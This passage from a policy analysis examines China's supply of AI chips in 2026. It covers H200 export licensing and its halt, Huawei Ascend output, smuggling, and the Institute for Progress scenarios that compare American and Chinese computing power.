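This agrees with a Reuters report, relayed by AsiaOne, that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Reuters also reported that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Those would be worth $16.5 billion at the official price, so Nvidia had probably not booked most of the sales, or the number is too high. If the number is right, adding it to the 87,000 gives 687,000, which is close to Grunewald's 730,000. In that case, he was nearly right about how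 many H200s Nvidia could supply but overestimated how many Beijing would let in.

Huawei did much better than Grunewald expected. Doubling IDC's count of its shipments in the first half of 2026 gives 153,000 to 229,000 B300-equivalents for the year, compared with his forecast of 80,000 or 118,000. His forecast covered 910Cs but not the 950PR, which probably needs no HBM.

| Channel | Grunewald's forecast (B300-equivalents) | Evidence by late 2026 |
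|---|---|---|
| Legal H200s | 192,000 | About 23,000 sold in the quarter to October; about 158,000 waiting in Hong Kong |
| Ascends made in China | 80,000 | 153,000–229,000, including any made with foreign parts |
| Smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad | 48,000 | No count for 2026; smuggling at the 2025 rate would add 130,000 |

The last row is the least certain. The high price of smuggled H200s suggests buyers still wanted more than they could get, but Tom's Hardware also reports that stricter Chinese customs checks made supplies patchy. Epoch AI thinks the breakup of several large smuggling operations may also have reduced the flow. Some of the Nvidia chips in IDC's count may have been smuggled too.

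The November rule makes it harder for Huawei to replace its stock of TSMC-made Ascend dies, which Patel and colleagues expected to be gone by then. Chip factories already had to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer was meant for a data centre, and Morrison Foerster reports that they now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

Without any smuggling, China would have acquired 176,000 to 252,000 B300-equivalents. If smugglers brought in as much as in 2025, the total would be 306,000 to 382,000. The forecast of 320,000 could therefore turn out about right even though its largest part was far too high. Chips from other Chinese designers, which Grunewald's breakdown leaves out, would add some more.

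### What one company can do with it

Six training runs on the scale of Grok 4 would take every chip that Grunewald expected China to acquire. The chips arrive over the whole year, and companies need many of them for other work. However, each run lasts only months, so the same chips can train several models one after another.

The chips also belong to many owners. The US government approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, and if those ten had split the 320,000 equally, none would have had enough for one such run. A company that received 10,000 H200s got about 2,600 B300-equivalents, a twentieth of what a run needs. DeepSeek's planned order of 160,000 Ascend 950DTs amounts to 21,000 B300-equivalents by TPP, or two fifths of what a run needs.

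ByteDance's cluster with Oracle would be enough for nearly five, and none of it counts toward the national total. Grunewald noted that one campus Oracle was building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, would house over 300,000 B300-equivalents, about as many as he expected all of China to acquire in the year. By contrast, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers in July, soon after releasing Kimi K3, because demand had outgrown its computing power, as Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*.

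## The H200 export decision and the argument over what the estimate shows

In late 2025 the US government was deciding whether Nvidia could sell China a better chip than the H20, and estimates of Chinese production became evidence in the dispute. In November President Trump turned down the B30A, a chip Nvidia had planned for the Chinese market that was in effect half of a B300. On 8 December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, Fortune (2025) reported. The United States would receive 25%, and Trump said President Xi had "responded positively", according to DW.

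### From approval to halt

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Officials had previously refused licences for such chips by default. They now judge each application separately if the chip's TPP is below 21,000, the ceiling JD Supra gives. The H200 qualifies because its TPP is about 15,800, but the B30A's is expected to be 30,000, which is above the ceiling.

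Exporters must certify that the United States has enough of the chip and that making it for China will not divert foundry capacity. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* mentions safeguards on remote access. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that chips shipped to China from outside the United States still faced a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to bring the chips through the United States, where the government could collect a 25% tariff.

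Before Trump announced that the US would allow H200 shipments to China, Beijing had already told Chinese companies not to use American technology, according to Pakistan Today's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). When the new rule came out, Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, cited a statement by David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, that China was rejecting the H200.

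By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but none had received any. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July that there had been only "minimal exports". At the same hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Trump of turning export controls into a bargaining chip.

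Beijing eventually let in small numbers of H200s for training. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) relays a July report that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 in total and wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

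*Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported that in late August Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter to 25 October, and stopped selling them. According to AsiaOne, Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive when Jensen Huang resigned in November, did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". In early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's approval.

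Chinese companies still wanted the chips. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (over $800,000) on the mainland, about three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered over 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, weaker Nvidia cards that comply with US limits, with a total list price of more than $35 billion. If each card has about the same TPP as an H20, the orders amount to 120,000 B300-equivalents, five times the computing power of the H200s that Nvidia sold in the quarter. But these figures count orders rather than deliveries, and Beijing banned another export-compliant card, the RTX Pro 6000D, in 2025.

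### Whether imports add to Chinese chips or replace them

One argument for selling the H200 was that Huawei would otherwise take the market. McGuire says that concern about Huawei becoming a viable competitor partly drove the decision. The production estimate bears directly on this argument. The Institute for Progress, which published its report on Hopper chips the day before Trump's announcement, reasoned that Chinese companies could not make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so American chips would add to China's supply. In simplified form:

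new computing power in China = the smaller of (demand) and (domestic output + imports)

As long as domestic output and imports together fall short of demand, every imported chip adds to China's total supply. Once they meet demand, further imports start to replace Chinese chips.

Huawei could not keep up with its orders in 2026 and H200 prices tripled, which supports the institute's view of the shortage. It is less clear how many imports China could have absorbed, because 虎嗅网 gives two very different measures of the shortage. If the 40% shortfall it reports at SMIC applied to all Chinese chips, unmet demand would be two thirds of output, or 153,000 to 229,000 B300-equivalents on the IDC-based estimate. The H200s in Hong Kong, at 158,000, would have filled most of that. If demand was ten times supply, as 虎嗅网 also reports, the H200s would have made little difference.

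Imports can also hurt Chinese chipmakers before replacing any of their chips. A large supply of H200s would probably have limited how much Huawei and other Chinese designers could raise prices in 2026, leaving them less profit to invest. The institute's argument about quantities doesn't cover this effect. It may be small if equipment limits expansion more than money does, which seems likely given the scale of state funding and the shortage of tools for making HBM.

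The Institute for Progress expected Beijing to create artificial demand for Chinese chips, and reserving inference for them does that. But in October 2025 it also thought China's restrictions on Nvidia chips would probably be short-lived or narrow over time if Beijing did not want to fall further behind. McGuire called the refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. A year later Beijing was holding back the H200, a better chip, as well. It seems to have accepted a loss of computing power to reduce its dependence on American technology, which suggests that it takes the risk of displacement more seriously than either analysis did.

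### The institute's export scenarios

The 31-fold American advantage in the October report assumes no exports and no smuggling. Two further scenarios add smuggled chips equal to 4% of American output, or 276,000 B300-equivalents, which is the share that the institute estimates smugglers took in 2024. This raises China's supply from 167,000 to 443,000, while American customers receive at most 5.17 million:

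smuggling, with extra production to replace the smuggled chips: 5.17 million ÷ 443,000 = 11.7

smuggling, with no extra production: 4.96 million ÷ 443,000 = 11.2

Smuggling on this scale would supply more computing power than all Chinese chipmakers combined. That amount is about twice the 130,000 B300-equivalents that Epoch AI's estimate implies for 2025. At that lower level, the American advantage would be 17 times instead of 11.7 times.

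In the institute's most conservative scenario for legal sales, China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output, in line with its share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. In the most aggressive scenarios, every American chip company sells to China. The institute first worked out these scenarios for the B30A. For the H200, the December report assumes that the same money buys 70% as much computing power as it would with the B30A.

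The December report gives different results in different places. Its summary says that unrestricted H200 sales would leave the United States with an advantage of between 6.7 and 1.2 times. The body gives 4.0 to 1.3 times if American companies use FP4 at scale, and then 6.7 to 2.1 times if they use it, so the first condition must be missing a "not". The conservative scenario can be approximately reconstructed at 8 bits:

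Chinese supply: 790,000 from H200s + 276,000 smuggled + 250,000 domestic = 1.32 million

American advantage: 5.17 million ÷ 1.32 million = 3.9

FP4 multiplies the American total by 2.4 and triples the value of the smuggled Blackwells, which raises the advantage to 6.6. These results are close to the report's 4.0 and 6.7, so the range is 4.0 to 1.3 without FP4 and 6.7 to 2.1 with it. The summary combines the two ranges into one, with 1.2 in place of the body's 1.3.

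| Scenario for 2026 | Measure | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| No exports or smuggling | TPP | 31 times |
| No exports or smuggling | 8-bit speed to full use of FP4 | 21 to 49 times |
| Smuggling only | TPP | 11.7 or 11.2 times |
| Unrestricted H200 sales | 8-bit speed | 4.0 to 1.3 times (1.2 in the summary) |
| Unrestricted H200 sales | Full use of FP4 | 6.7 to 2.1 times |
| Unrestricted B30A sales | TPP | 4.0 times, down to a Chinese advantage of 1.1 times |

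The report's main comparison also overstates the effect of the sales, because it compares the H200 scenarios, which include smuggled Blackwells, with a baseline that has no smuggling. If the baseline includes the same 276,000 smuggled chips, the American advantage at 8-bit precision is about 10 times before any H200 sales. The H200s in the conservative scenario therefore reduce the advantage from about 10 times to 4, whereas the report's comparison shows a fall from 21 to 4.

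Actual sales were far smaller than in any of these scenarios. Adding the roughly 23,000 B300-equivalents that Nvidia sold in the quarter to October lowers the institute's figure from 31 times to 27. If the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong had reached the mainland too, the figure would have been 15 times. Even the ten original American licences, at up to 100,000 chips each, would cover little more than half of the roughly 1.8 million H200s in the conservative scenario.

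Older chips matter in these scenarios because a buyer can make up for lower speed with quantity. The Institute for Progress estimates that a training cluster of H200s would cost about 50% more than a B300 cluster with the same 8-bit speed. Nvidia advertises Blackwells as 30 times better than the H200 for inference, but the institute calls this a best case. It divides the figure by 2 for FP4, 3.5 for networking and 2.5 for price, which leaves Blackwells 1.7 times better per dollar. The networking adjustment is the weakest because it assumes that China could link H200s in larger groups than Nvidia now supports. Industry experts told the institute that without those larger groups, Blackwells would be 2.5 to 5 times as cost-effective as H200s for running large mixture-of-experts models.

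### If Huawei makes far more chips

Analysts disagree about Huawei's output, so McGuire tested whether a much higher figure would matter. He assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, twice as many as in his main forecast, and that Nvidia's output would grow by 50% a year from 4.5 million chips. Huawei would still produce only 5%, 4% and 2% as much computing power as Nvidia in those years.

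The result for 2026 is easy to check. Half of Huawei's 2 million chips are 910Cs and half are 950s. A new Nvidia chip makes up a fifth of that company's output in its first year, so if Nvidia's other chips are all B300s:

Huawei: 1 million × 12,000 + 1 million × 8,000 = 20 billion TPP

Nvidia: 6.75 million × (80% × 60,000 + 20% × 140,000) = 513 billion TPP

ratio: 3.9%

One passage in McGuire's analysis gives about 5% for 2026, but the calculation supports the 4% in his summary. Measuring by TPP favours Nvidia. Measured by 8-bit performance instead, using Epoch AI's average for an Nvidia chip, Huawei's share would be 4.8%. Huawei would have to make 6.4 million Ascend 950s in 2026 to reach 10% by TPP.

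McGuire described 800,000 chips in 2025 as double the highest public estimates, although Patel and colleagues had forecast 805,000 that September. Huawei shipped 812,000, so the assumption he presented as very aggressive was almost exactly right. For 2026, the projections from IDC's count and Epoch AI's model fall between 1.1 and 1.5 million, above his main forecast of 1 million but below the 2 million in his test. His conclusion still holds because the test allowed for an error this large.

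The 2027 figure also depends on Huawei following its September 2025 roadmap, which it has since accelerated. If the 4 million chips were twice as fast as an Ascend 950, the figure would rise from 2% to about 4%.

McGuire also calculated that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power that year than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029. By his calculation, if four companies shared the chips equally, each could build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus, the largest in operation when he wrote. Nvidia sold about 87,000 H200s for $2.4 billion.

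### The case for selling

Supporters of the sales are concerned with which chips and software the world's developers use over many years, so they can accept that Chinese output is low and still favor the sales. In April 2026 Huang said that "to concede that market" would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

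In its December report, the institute considers the argument that if the United States banned all AI chip sales, Beijing might send Huawei's chips to DeepSeek instead of less expert state buyers, and DeepSeek's engineers would improve Huawei's software. Some of this has happened with DeepSeek's V4 and Zhipu's GLM-5. Each improvement makes it easier for other companies to leave Nvidia.

The institute replies that pressure from Beijing pushed DeepSeek to try training on Huawei's Ascends, even though it owned Nvidia's Hoppers and could rent Blackwells. Chinese developers also remained heavily dependent on foreign chips under the controls. ChinaTalk estimates that imported, smuggled and rented foreign chips make up about two thirds of the computing power available to Chinese companies. The institute adds that better software will not help much if Huawei cannot make enough chips. This argument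 is persuasive for 2026 but less so for later years, since the software would still be there if the shortage eased.

Lost revenue is a weaker argument so far. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October, up 103% from a year earlier, even though it sold little to China.

Another argument is that controls speed up Chinese investment. TrendForce makes this argument about the domestic supply chain, and the 950PR is a good example because it probably avoids HBM. China's rejection of the H200 also fits, since a government that has lost access to foreign chips before has reason not to rely on them again. But Beijing began spending on advanced chips long before the 2022 controls. The institute cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's production of Ascend dies would grow about 2.75-fold between the first and last quarters of 2026, and thinks H200 sales would not make Beijing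 scale this back. The size of any acceleration is unknown because nobody can observe how fast China would have expanded without the controls.

Supporters can also argue that present output is a poor predictor of future output, and past forecasts support this. In June 2025 the Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, a quarter of what Huawei alone shipped. The institute's forecast of Chinese output in 2026 also looks too low. However, it underestimated foreign production by a similar proportion, so the ratio between them changes little. Even under Epoch AI's generous projection for 2030, Huawei would produce only 3% to 4% as much as Nvidia if Nvidia keeps growing at the expected rate.

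### Premises beyond the estimate

Several of the estimates come from people who argue for export controls. The institute's reports recommend keeping powerful chips from China, and the subtitle of McGuire's analysis says that the controls should remain. Fist also co-wrote the smuggling estimate behind the institute's figure of 11.7 times. On the other side, Nvidia has sales at stake. The low production ratio does not depend on the advocates' estimates, because figures from Epoch AI, IDC and DIGITIMES also put it in the low single digits. The advocates' judgement matters more in choosing scenarios and predicting what Beijing will do.

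The table sets out how far a low production figure supports the main claims in the debate.

| Claim | What low Chinese output supports | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei could not have replaced large H200 imports in 2026 | Most of the claim | Evidence that Chinese demand was well above domestic supply |
| H200 sales would not slow Huawei's expansion | Huawei could still sell what it made in 2026 | A forecast of investment if prices and profits were lower |
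| Refusing to sell chips keeps American AI models ahead | A large gap in newly made chips | Evidence on rented, smuggled and older chips, and on how much computing power determines a model's quality |
| The gap will last | A starting point | Forecasts of Chinese equipment, memory and yields, and of foreign growth |

The claim about American models needs the most additional evidence. In October 2025 the Institute for Progress estimated the existing American advantage in AI supercomputing at about fivefold, far below the 31-fold advantage it forecast for newly made chips. The smaller figure better reflects the computing power developers could use at the time. A lead in computing power also does not guarantee better models, since a developer with more efficient methods can get the same result with fewer chips.

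The argument also depends on which controls the estimate supports. The approval changed only the ban on selling H200s to China, not the restrictions on chipmaking tools, HBM and access to TSMC that limit what China can make. Someone could therefore accept the 2% figure, support strict controls on tools and still favour selling H200s. The institute opposes such sales because they would reduce the American advantage immediately, but it considers tighter controls on tools the best way to preserve that advantage in the long term. It recommends barring all exports to China of the immersion lithography machines needed for advanced chips, including older models.
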